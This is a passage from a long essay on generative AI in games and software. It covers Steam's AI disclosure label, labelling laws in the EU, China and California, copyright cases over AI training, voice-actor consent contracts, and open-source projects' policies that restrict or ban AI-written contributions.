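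Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn’t ‘Irresponsible’ For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* (2026) gave the most useful reply, because its writer, Timothy Geigner, agrees with Sweeney about the mob. Geigner thinks it is a mistake to prejudge every game that used any AI, and has criticised games journalists for doing it, but he argues that hiding the information from "the very people that pay for these games" does not solve the problem. The game developer Mike Bithell called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance", and the composer Joris de Man said gamers have a right to know, as The Dispute Index recorded. A former Valve developer said "You're just treating players like they're stupid", as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Former Valve dev hits back at Epic Games CEO's claims*.

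Some of the label's supporters run the kind of small company that Sweeney wants to protect. Burgee expects that if AI games gain a foothold, "passionate indie developers" will become more popular than ever. The label helps small studios that don't use AI stand out, but Sweeney considers only the small developers it hurts.

Brandon Sheffield, the director of *Demonschool*, supports the rule "even if many devs simply don't disclose it". I think that concession damages the case for disclosure more than anything Sweeney has said. If the label reduces sales and Valve rarely catches studios that don't disclose, only the honest studios lose sales. In the 2026 survey of Steam users, only 17% trusted developers to be open about AI in pictures and sound, according to Game Industry Library's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games*. Players who distrust the notices will also doubt that a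 game without one was made without AI, which makes the label less useful to studios that avoided AI.

### What game workers want

In March 2026 the trade site GamesIndustry.biz published a survey of 826 people who work in games. PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think generative* reported that 88.4% of them thought Steam should make developers declare their use of generative AI.

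Respondents agreed much less about which uses of AI should be disclosed. Asked whether they agreed with Valve's approach of requiring developers to declare AI "only for content 'consumed by players', rather than for efficiency tools", 48.7% answered "no", 32.1% "yes", and 19.2% "maybe or don't know". A "no" could come from someone who wants more disclosure or from someone who wants none, but at most 11.6% of respondents did not back mandatory disclosure. Even if all of them answered "no", at least 37% of the whole sample want disclosure and reject Valve's approach. Most of that group presumably want disclosure to cover more.

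Carcasole also reports that 76.8% of respondents would disclose AI use if they used it only for concept work, and 70.8% would do so even for administrative work, which presumably includes emails like the ones Swen Vincke polished with AI. When asked about the format, 51.9% preferred a checklist of how a game used AI, 28.4% a plain yes or no, and 13.7% a full account.

Most respondents would tell players about AI use even at a stage where they see little wrong with it. Some 82.9% thought it was fine to generate placeholder voices early in development if actors replaced them later, and 76.8% would disclose AI use in concept work, so at least 59% of the sample must hold both views.

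The sample probably exaggerates the industry's enthusiasm. Nearly two thirds of respondents (64.8%) worked in studios of up to 49 people, and only 19.7% in companies with more than 250. More importantly, 78.1% said they never use AI at all, so they could easily support a disclosure rule, or promise to disclose AI use, without having to label their own work. Even so, the survey makes it hard for Sweeney to claim to speak for small studios in general. One respondent who backed clear disclosure expected it to be temporary, predicting that players would stop caring "and then we won't disclose it anymore".

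Players also seem to want more disclosure than Valve requires. WN Hub reported that 55.7% of respondents to the survey of Steam users wanted a label when studios use coding agents such as Claude Code, which Valve appears to exempt.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the European Union, China and California have gone beyond asking stores to write rules, but mostly to address other dangers, such as fake videos of real people.

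Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI generators must mark the resulting sound, images, video and text so that other software can recognise it as AI-generated. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to comply, two months less than the European Commission had proposed. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt, as are tools that don't substantially change the user's input, so a grammar checker that fixes commas doesn't have to mark the text.

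The Act requires a visible label in only two cases, and whoever publishes the material professionally has to add it. The first case is a deepfake, which means an AI-generated or AI-altered picture, recording or video that resembles real people, places, objects or events and would falsely seem authentic. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the publisher still has to disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For a film with a generated double of a dead politician, a notice in the credits might be enough.

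The second case is AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, and here the exception is wide. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can publish a council report drafted by a chatbot and checked by an editor without telling readers, while a website that posts the same draft without reviewing it has to label it. In effect, a responsible editor takes the place of disclosure, which is reasonable if editors catch the chatbot's mistakes, but much less so if they skim fluent copy and approve it.

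A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply with Article 50, which binds them whether or not they sign the code. Its first draft, from December 2025, proposed using a common icon for visible labels and combining several kinds of hidden mark, because no single kind is reliable enough. It also proposed distinguishing fully AI-generated material from AI-assisted material, much as Steam's critics want.

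China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and place duties on more people. Services that generate text, pictures, sound or video must put a hidden label in the file's data, and must add one that people can see or hear if the result could mislead the public. Users who post AI material must declare it. Platforms must check uploads and tell viewers that a post is AI-generated if the hidden label confirms it, that it may be if only the uploader declares it, and that it is suspected to be if the platform finds other traces of AI. The measures have no general exception for art. A user can ask a service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first tell the user that they are responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

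An amendment moved the start of California's AI Transparency Act from January to 2 August 2026. It applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool for checking whether material came from their system. The law doesn't cover text. From January 2027 large online platforms must show users the origin data that files carry, and from 2028 makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option to record such data. The law exempts products that provide only video games, films, television or similar entertainment that their users didn't make.

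For a game like *Tomb Raider*, Valve's rule is stricter than the EU's law or California's, neither of which would have required the game's notice. The EU requires a visible label on pictures only if they are deepfakes, and a picture of a mossy stone door in an invented tomb isn't a deepfake. California's duties don't apply to game studios.

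## The case for consent

An AI notice on a store page helps buyers who want to avoid generated art, but not the painters whose pictures were used to train the generator. Many of them object that a company copied their work without asking, years before the game went on sale. They want a say over what companies do with their work, voices and faces, and would want it just as much if every studio used AI.

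### Permission for what

Suppose an illustrator is known for her paintings of ruined temples. A company copies them from the web and trains an image generator on them. A game studio later uses the generator to make temples in her style. Then her own employer tells her to correct generated first drafts instead of painting her own. She could reasonably agree to any one of these and refuse the other two.

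The law protects artists unevenly. Copyright covers the copying of a painter's work, so training on it raises a copyright question. Copyright doesn't cover her style, which other painters have always been free to imitate. Voices get somewhat more protection than style. In 1988 a US appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement that used a sound-alike after she had declined to sing in it. In July 2025 a New York judge let two voice actors proceed with a lawsuit against Lovo, a company that sells AI voices. The actors said they had made recordings on the understanding that these were for research or test scripts. The judge rejected their argument that copyright covers the sound of a voice, but allowed claims under state law and for breach of contract.

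Employees have the least control. An employer normally owns what its staff draw at work, so it can license their pictures for training without asking them. Hollywood's screenwriters got some protection from their union's 2023 contract, which bars studios from requiring writers to use AI software. An illustrator without such a contract who is told to use AI usually has to do so or look for another job.

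### Popularity and permission

Millions of people swapped songs on Napster around 2000, but its popularity did not mean that the musicians had given permission. Listening online later became nearly universal, but mostly through services that pay for licences. People who want consent can therefore accept Sweeney's whole forecast about AI in games and still argue about the terms on which it comes true.

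Wide use limits which remedies are realistic. A company can't easily remove one illustrator's influence from a finished model, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A creator who objects at that stage can hope for payment or a say in the next model, but it is too late for her to keep her work out of the existing one.

### When US law requires permission

US law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors, and the arguments about AI have mostly concerned the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original. Two California judges applied this test to chatbots in the same week of June 2025. Both ruled for the AI company on training, but for very different reasons.

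Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a library of books by downloading more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Later it bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that training Claude on books was fair use because its purpose was "exceedingly transformative". He ruled that scanning the bought copies was also fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. He did not decide whether Claude could lawfully give users copies of the books' text, because the authors who sued had not alleged that it did.

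This means that a company may train on a novelist's book after buying one used copy, a sale that earns her nothing.

Two days later, in the same court's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances". He was worried about *market dilution*. A model trained on biographies, for example, can produce endless new ones. These may not hurt Robert Caro's famous book about Lyndon Johnson, but they could take readers from lesser-known biographies of Johnson. Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the thirteen authors who had sued presented no evidence of such harm. The ruling affects only those authors, and he stressed that it does not make Meta's training lawful.

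The best argument against requiring consent is that people learn from published books without asking anyone. The judges disagreed over it. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to competing books. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt", because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

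His answer is convincing about economic harm. It is less help to someone who thinks the copying itself is wrong, because scale doesn't explain why a machine should need permission to learn from a book if a child doesn't. A better answer for that person is that the child only reads the book, while Anthropic copied each book it selected so many times that it told the court even estimating the number of copies would be impractical. Still, a rule that every use needs permission would forbid parody and quotation in reviews, which artists and critics depend on, so the case for consent has to explain which uses should need permission.

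Judges have also disagreed about lost licence fees. The authors suing Meta argued that unpaid training had cost them the chance to sell training licences, and Chhabria called this a clear loser. The usual objection is that the argument is circular, because authors lose a fee only if the company needed a licence, which is the question before the court. A Delaware judge had taken the opposite view that February, ruling that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025). The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued in a brief against OpenAI this October that a robust market in training licences now exists. The lost-fee argument looks less circular as companies sign more of these deals.

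The Delaware case concerned ROSS Intelligence, a now defunct company that built a search engine for lawyers. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its database, Westlaw. The trial judge found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes.

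On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision against ROSS. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that copying them was not fair use because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had run advertisements comparing the two.

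She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that the search engine only returned passages from existing opinions and produced no new text. The decision so leaves open whether a company may train a chatbot on novels. Copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to come up in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the rights holders' view, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

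The decision, which some artists welcome, protected the consent of Thomson Reuters, which owned the headnotes, rather than that of the editors who wrote them. As the owner, Thomson Reuters needed no permission from the editors, and it had trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes.

### What $1.5 billion paid for

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. It settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. That is about $3,000 a book, four times the usual minimum award of $750.

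The settlement paid for piracy, not for permission to train, and Alsup had already ruled that training on books was fair use. Under the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), authors and publishers gave up their claims over past copying, including copying for training, but kept any claims over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Because the parties settled, no appeals court ruled on Alsup's reasoning, and The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* noted that the deal sets no precedent.

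Many writers got nothing from the settlement. Anthropic downloaded seven million copies, but only 482,460 works qualified. Some of the copies were duplicates, but the settlement also left out books whose publishers had not registered them in time with the US Copyright Office. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), one author complained of losing the payment on three books because a publisher had failed to register them, while the same publisher would take half the money for two others. By default, author and publisher split the money evenly if the publishing contract is still in force. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stood to receive about $21 million before fees. Several appeals followed the settlement's approval, mostly over lawyers' fees.

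### Opting out in Europe

European Union law, by contrast, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for *text and data mining*, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns, unless the owner has reserved the right. For material on the web, the owner has to do this in a form that software can read. If the exception covers AI training, a creator who doesn't reserve the right in effect consents to it.

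Opting out is easy for a newspaper that controls its own site. It works much less well for the temple painter, who can add a notice to her own pages but not to every forum where fans have posted her pictures. It also has no effect on models that companies trained before she knew about them. When the British government proposed a similar system in December 2024, about 3% of respondents to its online questionnaire supported it, and the government has since backed away from the plan.

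Whether the exception covers training is not yet settled, but an answer is close. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the EU's highest court on 3 November in its first case about generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, had sued over Google's chatbot, Gemini. Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini's models on the publisher's articles. He still gave a partly provisional view, accepting that training involves copying. His analysis points towards allowing it under the exception, since he found no conflict with the normal sale of the works and no unreasonable harm to their owners.

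He was less favourable to Google on Gemini's use of news articles after training. Gemini can fetch an article when a user asks a question and base its answer on it. He warned that this may breach publishers' rights, Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported. The judges don't have to follow his advice.

National courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could reproduce them. The court held that this was copying and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stability AI's image generator was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. Getty had dropped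 its main claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain, so the judge did not decide whether training in Britain needs permission. She did find limited trademark infringement in generated pictures that reproduced Getty's watermark.

### Finding and paying the owners

The Anthropic settlement is strong evidence that companies can trace the owners of books, although they often say that they can't trace millions of contributors. The administrator gathered addresses from the Authors Guild, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and other sources, and sent notices that reached owners of 99.5% of the listed works. People claimed 91.3% of the works. The administrator's estimated expenses were about $15 million, or roughly $31 a work.

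Registered books are the easiest works to identify because they have standard numbers and named publishers, while a photograph reposted on a forum may have neither a name nor a date. Working out how much each book contributed to a particular answer from Claude is much harder, but a company needs to do that only if it wants to pay people according to how much their work influenced the answer. It can ask permission as long as it knows what it is about to copy.

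Bargaining is a more serious problem. Meta at first wanted to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But it found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the right to license books for training, and that no organisation could license on behalf of them all. Chhabria was unmoved, writing that if companies need the books so badly "they will figure out a way" to pay. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) replied that there is evidence that the cost and logistics would be prohibitive. Some of the difficulty comes from companies not trying. By Alsup's account, Anthropic's book buyer sent major publishers "an email or two" about licences and then let the conversations lapse, at about the time another technology company reached a deal with a major publisher.

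Suppose a training licence cost $3,000 a book, the same as the settlement. A million books would cost $3 billion, which the largest AI companies could pay. A startup with $30 million could license 10,000 books and would have nothing left for computers. Owners can also refuse. ROSS, which wanted to take Westlaw's customers, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence and didn't get one. In its appeal, ROSS said its product increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). The best argument against a strict consent rule is that it would have let the dominant company in legal research keep out a cheaper rival, however many people the rival could have helped.

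Music has a partial solution. Radio stations pay collecting societies, which distribute the money to songwriters. Small stations pay less than large ones, and AI companies could pay for training the same way, with fees based on revenue. But radio stations don't ask each songwriter before playing a song. A scheme simple enough for a startup to use would probably pay the temple painter without letting her refuse, and the right to refuse is what many creators want most.

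### Who owns a generated picture

American copyright law gives publishers a reason to keep people involved. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that copyright protects only what a person contributed, and that writing a prompt does not give someone enough control over the resulting picture to own it. A person can still own text they wrote, a creative arrangement of generated pictures, or sufficiently creative changes to them. The Office had already applied this approach in 2023 to the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, registering the words and the arrangement but not the individual pictures, which its author, Kris Kashtanova, had made with the image generator Midjourney.

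If a studio puts the generated mossy stone door into its game unchanged, copyright probably won't stop a rival from copying the door. If an artist repaints the moss and hinges, the studio can own the repainting but not the generated stone underneath.

The incentive is therefore strongest for whatever the studio most wants to control, such as a heroine who will appear in sequels and on T-shirts. It is weak for wallpaper, which nobody is likely to copy, and for code that rivals never see. A studio can also gain by not disclosing its use of AI, because the Office relies on applicants to declare generated material. The studio may get a registration it shouldn't have, although it risks losing it if the truth comes out in court. Doubts about ownership are also one reason some open-source projects refuse AI-written code.

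None of this helps the painters whose work trained the generator. They have no more claim to the generated door than the studio does.

### Contracts for voices

Voice actors have gone furthest in writing consent into their contracts. Members of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, were on strike against major game companies from July 2024 until June 2025, largely over AI, and approved a new agreement in July 2025. The agreement covers *digital replicas*, which are AI copies of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness.

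Suppose an actor plays a castle guard, and the studio wants to generate another 500 lines in his voice. Under the agreement, it needs his consent and has to disclose how it intends to use the replica. A consent form that describes extra lines for this game might not cover the sequel. The actor can also suspend his consent to new material during a strike. Without that term, the studio could keep generating the guard's lines while the actor was on strike, and a strike by voice actors would lose much of its force.

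The agreement binds only companies that sign it. It is also weakest when a studio generates a voice, such as a guard's, that doesn't sound like any identifiable actor, because there is then no one to ask for consent.

*Arc Raiders*, released in October 2025 by the Swedish studio Embark, shows how far consent can resolve objections to AI-generated voices. Characters in the game call out items, places and compass directions, and Embark generated many of these lines with text-to-speech software based on recordings of real actors. The game's design director, Virgil Watkins, said the studio had hired voice actors whose contracts covered this use. He did not name the actors or say what they were paid. The software lets the studio keep adding items to the game and have their names spoken without booking an actor.

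If Watkins's account is right, Embark had permission both to use the recordings and to imitate the voices. Eurogamer still attacked the generated speech in a review that gave the game two stars out of five. Some critics found the delivery flat, and others minded that a successful studio was saving money on actors. The second complaint concerns actors who signed nothing but whom Embark would otherwise have booked for later sessions. It also raises doubt about the consent itself, because an actor who refuses such a clause may lose the job to one who accepts it. Embark's chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, said in 2026 that the studio had since re-recorded some lines with actors because a professional was better than AI.

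Sweeney's own company had a similar dispute in May 2025. Epic added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who could talk with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family agreed to the use of his voice, but they could not agree on behalf of the union actors who had also been voicing Vader in games. SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint because Epic's subsidiary had not bargained with the union before using AI for those actors' work.

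### Models trained on licensed work

Some companies have tried to meet the objection by training only on material they have permission to use. Adobe built its Firefly image generator mainly from Adobe Stock, its own library of pictures for sale, along with openly licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. It pays a bonus to the photographers and illustrators whose work is in the library, but many of them had accepted Adobe's terms before image generators existed, and some said they had never knowingly agreed to their work being used this way. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some by Midjourney, which had trained on artists' work without asking, so Firefly relied indirectly on work used without permission.

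HarperCollins handled consent better in 2024, when it asked writers individually whether a technology company could train AI on certain non-fiction books of theirs for three years in return for $2,500 to the author. Writers could refuse, and some did so publicly.

Licensed models also have to be good enough for people to choose them. In 2025, researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, and trained two small language models on it. The models did about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, a respectable result but far below today's best. Openly licensed text also raises a milder version of the Adobe Stock problem, since someone who let others reuse an essay in 2010 probably didn't have AI training in mind.

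The objection to training would not apply to a model trained only on work whose makers understood the request and could refuse. But the temple painter's employer could still order her to use the model, and a studio could still ask it for something close to her style. Consent would not remove the market harm that worried Chhabria either. A company could train a model to write romances once enough romance novelists agreed. Novelists who refused would keep their books out of the model but would still have to compete with what it wrote.

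## The case for refusing AI in particular venues

A magazine can spare its writers from competing with AI in its own pages by refusing AI-generated stories. A prize jury, a record shop or a software project can do the same without waiting for a court ruling. Chess tournaments already ban help from computers. Programs have beaten the best human players for about twenty years, but a player who consults one during a game is cheating. This rule matters more now that anyone can run such a program on a phone than it did when few people owned one.

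People who defend these refusals can accept Sweeney's whole forecast. Editors already reject good stories for being too long or in the wrong genre, and the writers send them elsewhere. An editor who rejects AI stories makes no claim about what other magazines should print. The argument is weaker for larger venues. If Steam refused every game made with AI, many developers would have almost nowhere else to sell their games.

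Venues that refuse AI cite legal doubt, poor quality, the time it takes to review submissions, fairness to human makers, or the kind of community they want to be. The reason determines how far a rule needs to go. For example, a project worried only about copyright can let an AI agent look for bugs, but one that wants its code written by people has to refuse AI code even when it is flawless.

### What Gentoo banned

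Gentoo, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux, has one of the oldest and broadest bans. On 14 April 2024 its council voted unanimously to forbid contributions "created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools" (Górny, 2024, *AI policy approved*). Read literally, the ban covers a bug report that a volunteer wrote in Polish and put through a translation program. The council can revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns.

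Michał Górny, the Gentoo developer who proposed the ban, had listed the same three concerns. He saw a considerable risk that the tools would produce material Gentoo couldn't legally use. He accepted that careful people might get useful help from them, but he didn't trust every contributor to be careful. His ethical objections included wasted energy, layoffs and spam. He also thought Gentoo could add "made by real people" to its list of advantages.

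The argument about quality has weakened the most. An agent has since fixed a bug in ClickHouse that people had failed to fix three times, so a project that refuses all AI code now turns away some good code. Górny's worry about careless contributors still holds, because people can submit a better tool's output without checking it. Court rulings could remove much of the copyright worry. The wish for work "made by real people" would remain a reason for the ban even if AI code were perfect and free of legal risk.

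That slogan applies to only part of Gentoo, though. The ban covers Gentoo's documentation, its discussions, and the recipes for building and installing the software it packages. Górny limited his proposal to Gentoo's own "original" content because the project can't control how outsiders write that software. Gentoo's users still get a Linux kernel with AI-assisted fixes.

### Legal doubt at NetBSD and GCC

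NetBSD, another operating system that volunteers maintain, adopted a narrower rule. Its developers must presume that code from a language model is "tainted", and they need written approval from the project's core team before adding it. The requirement is part of an older rule that developers must check the licence on any code they didn't write, and the only reason it implies is legal doubt. A message in the project's bug archive, NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), dates the wording to May 2024.

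AI code raises two legal worries. It may copy somebody else's work, in which case the project may have no right to distribute it. Or it may belong to nobody, because copyright protects only what people contribute, in which case the project can distribute it but can't make others obey its licence. The second worry is serious for projects that use the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code.

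GCC is a widely used compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a computer can run. The project announced its AI policy on 29 July 2026, according to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte, 2026). Under GCC's *AI Policy*, maintainers decline any "legally significant" contribution that includes or derives from a language model's output. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* puts the threshold at around 15 lines of code or text, a figure from older guidelines about when copyright applies. Smaller edits by the same person can together reach that threshold.

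Suppose a contributor uses an agent to investigate a crash in GCC. If the agent finds the fault and she writes the repair herself, GCC's policy doesn't apply. If the agent writes a six-line repair, a maintainer may accept it as long as she marks it "Assisted-by". If the agent writes 60 lines, GCC declines them, even if she rewords them, because her version would still derive from the agent's. But if those 60 lines are a test that checks for the crash, a maintainer may accept them. Tests aren't part of the compiler that people run, so GCC could delete one later without changing how the compiler works.

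A line-count threshold suits concerns about copyright much better than concerns about quality, since three wrong lines can break a compiler as badly as 60. To protect quality, GCC requires that a person understand each change and be ready to answer questions about it.

The policy has another gap because GCC exempts code it imports from other projects, such as libsanitizer, a library that helps programmers catch memory errors. Libsanitizer comes from LLVM, a rival compiler project that accepts AI-assisted code, so such code can enter GCC through it. GCC has promised to review the whole policy by the start of 2027.

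### Reviewers' time at LLVM

LLVM and GCC do much the same job under opposite rules on AI, so writing compilers doesn't require either rule. LLVM lets contributors use any tools they like, but they must read and review all AI output themselves before asking anyone else to, be able to answer questions about it, and label substantial amounts of it. The project adopted this policy after seeing more AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

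Someone with an agent can produce ten changes in an afternoon. If each takes 40 minutes to review, maintainers will spend nearly seven hours reviewing them, and the sender may not have read any of the code. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if it takes more effort to review than it is worth. Both people and agents can write code that passes or fails that test, so the test doesn't justify a total ban on AI code.

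A ban is easier to apply because a maintainer can reject a contribution that the submitter admits was made with AI without assessing its merit. Hora and Robbes recorded that the maintainers of Immich, a program for storing photographs, ask people not to submit AI-generated code because it tends to need so much back-and-forth.

LLVM refuses AI in a few places. It bars agents that act in its online spaces without a person's approval, except for one bot that maintains build files. It also forbids AI fixes for problems labelled "good first issue", which it sets aside so newcomers can learn the code. Better AI would make the second rule more necessary, because agents could finish every easy task before a newcomer got to it. The project needs some of those newcomers to become maintainers.

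### Linux drops its tag

The Linux kernel's developers also accept AI help, but a named person must take responsibility for it. Contributors certify their right to submit code by adding a "Signed-off-by" line. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding that line and requires the person who adds it to review all the AI-generated code first. An AI assistant that finds a bug must write and test a fix, and only a person may send anything. The developers explain that maintainers currently waste too much time on unverified reports.

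Earlier in 2026 the Linux kernel developers also wanted an "Assisted-by: LLM" tag on each change made with AI, but the current text no longer mentions one. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, proposed dropping the tag because many contributors didn't know about it or left it out on purpose, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, argued that clear expectations are necessary even if some people ignore them. Torvalds replied that he would not make "stupid rules" against using particular tools, and sarcastically suggested that developers also give up compilers and write assembly code.

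His comparison is weaker than it sounds. A compiler translates code by fixed rules, so reviewers can read what the programmer wrote and ignore the compiler's output. When an AI writes the code, reviewers have to read the AI's output.

Maintainers still want to know how a change was made, but that information will go in the message that accompanies a set of changes rather than in the permanent record. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), which quotes LWN on this, objects that nobody will be able to tell later which defects came from AI. It also predicts that the GPL will become unenforceable in the United States because nobody will know which parts people wrote.

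The first objection is reasonable, but the second goes too far, because a company that wanted to ignore the licence would still have to remove three decades of human-written code. The second objection would be stronger for a new project written mostly by agents.

Individual Linux maintainers can depart from Torvalds's view. The kernel developers' guidelines on tool-generated content let them treat such a contribution like any other, ask for extra testing or "reject it outright". A project that accepts AI overall can therefore contain smaller venues that refuse it.

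### Debian votes against a ban

In August 2026 the developers of Debian, a version of Linux that many others are based on, voted on eight proposals about AI. The strictest would have added a ban on AI-assisted contributions to Debian's Social Contract, the project's founding promise to its users. Its supporters argued, among other things, that newcomers who depend on AI never learn enough to replace developers who burn out. On enforcement, they called the ban "a statement of intent" and trusted the community to follow it in good faith.

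Debian voters rejected a ban on AI, with 144 preferring it to "none of the above" and 257 preferring "none of the above", according to *General Resolution* (2026). The ban needed three votes in favour for each one against. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI, holds contributors responsible for what they submit, and encourages disclosure without requiring it.

A milder restriction, "Debian is created by humans", did better. It would have kept AI output out of direct contributions but let developers use AI for research and analysis, much as GCC does. It beat "none of the above" by 213 votes to 192 but lost to the winning proposal by 251 to 139. So more than a third of the voters who ranked one of these two proposals above the other preferred to keep AI output out of direct contributions.

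Even the strictest proposal exempted software that Debian takes from other projects. One losing proposal called for developers to reject AI as far as practical, but described a complete ban as impractical because many of those projects use it. Debian and Gentoo made opposite decisions about AI use by their own contributors, but users of either system may run the same AI-assisted programs.

### Sites that host other people's code

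Codeberg is a non-profit site where programmers store and develop open-source projects. In July 2026 its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to stop hosting what they call "vibe-coded" projects. Around half of active members took part. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported that the new terms prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI. Members also approved a promise never to train AI on users' code or data.

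Codeberg cited the cost of storage and computing, a reason that Gentoo's council didn't have. Some projects with one developer and virtually no users consume as much as the site's largest community projects, because an agent writes and tests code all day. A type of drive that cost €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700. A limit on storage and computing time would address this more directly than a rule about authorship, and would also cover wasteful projects that people wrote. But Codeberg also objects to what it sees as AI's damage to trust and collaboration, which such a limit wouldn't address.

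Codeberg's rule is milder in practice than a complete ban on AI. Codeberg says that projects with an active community or a long history before AI are unlikely to be affected, even if their maintainers accept some AI-generated contributions. It will probably tolerate small experiments. Projects that AI agents create autonomously, or that people write and maintain with heavy use of AI, may have to move to another host.

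The programmer Armin Ronacher accepts that Codeberg is entirely within its rights, but says he couldn't say what percentage of his own recent work he wrote himself. He also wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral, because other people's projects depend on it. This concern about dependence is a stronger objection to Codeberg's rule than to Gentoo's. Gentoo can decline one contribution without affecting the contributor's other work, while a project that has to leave its host must move its code, discussions and users. Codeberg's guidelines reduce the problem by exempting most established projects, but they are informal and moderators will have to interpret them.

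SourceHut, a smaller host, chose a much stricter rule, which took effect for new projects on 10 September 2026. It prohibits original content written with generative AI, including code, emails and bug reports. It also excludes software that has generative AI features, even if people wrote all of the code. SourceHut (2026) cited the load on its servers but said its reasons were mainly political and ethical, above all the effect on the climate.

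SourceHut still allows copies of outside projects such as the Linux kernel. Programmers may also ask a chatbot to review their work or look for security flaws, as long as they write the code themselves, although SourceHut discourages this. Existing projects can stay if they stop using AI, and those that won't stop have no fixed deadline for leaving. SourceHut relies on users' honesty instead of detectors, but it will suspend people it finds lying.

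### How many projects refuse

Few popular projects refuse AI, despite the attention these cases get. Hora and Robbes examined 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found that 118 had AI policies for contributors. Of those policies, 60 welcome AI, 32 permit it and 26 discourage it. Of the 118 policies, 60 require contributors to disclose AI use and 88 require a person to oversee the work.

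The researchers found no AI policy for the other 882 projects. The 26 that discourage AI are 22% of the projects with a policy but only 2.6% of the whole sample. A missing policy is weak evidence of approval, though, because some maintainers may reject bad AI code under their ordinary rules. The sample also leaves out projects developed away from GitHub, such as GCC and NetBSD. It may miss opponents of AI in particular, since some of them avoid GitHub because its owner, Microsoft, sells an AI coding assistant.

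"Discourage" covers a wide range of rules. The makers of Mastodon, a social network, say they generally don't encourage AI-assisted contributions because they value human interaction. NewPipe, a video app, generally prohibits AI for new features and larger changes. The developer of the file server copyparty refuses all AI-written code and advertises "100% organic, free-range, human-written software". The projects lazygit and PocketBase no longer accept code changes from outsiders, which saves reviewers' time but also turns away careful people who never use AI.

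Some projects refuse AI in one place but not in another. The foundation behind Godot, an open-source game engine, tightened its rules on AI contributions. In *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, a discussion on the engine's forum, one user welcomed the change but asked about Godot's add-on store, where AI-made add-ons seemed to be multiplying.

### A prize, a shop, an encyclopedia and a publisher

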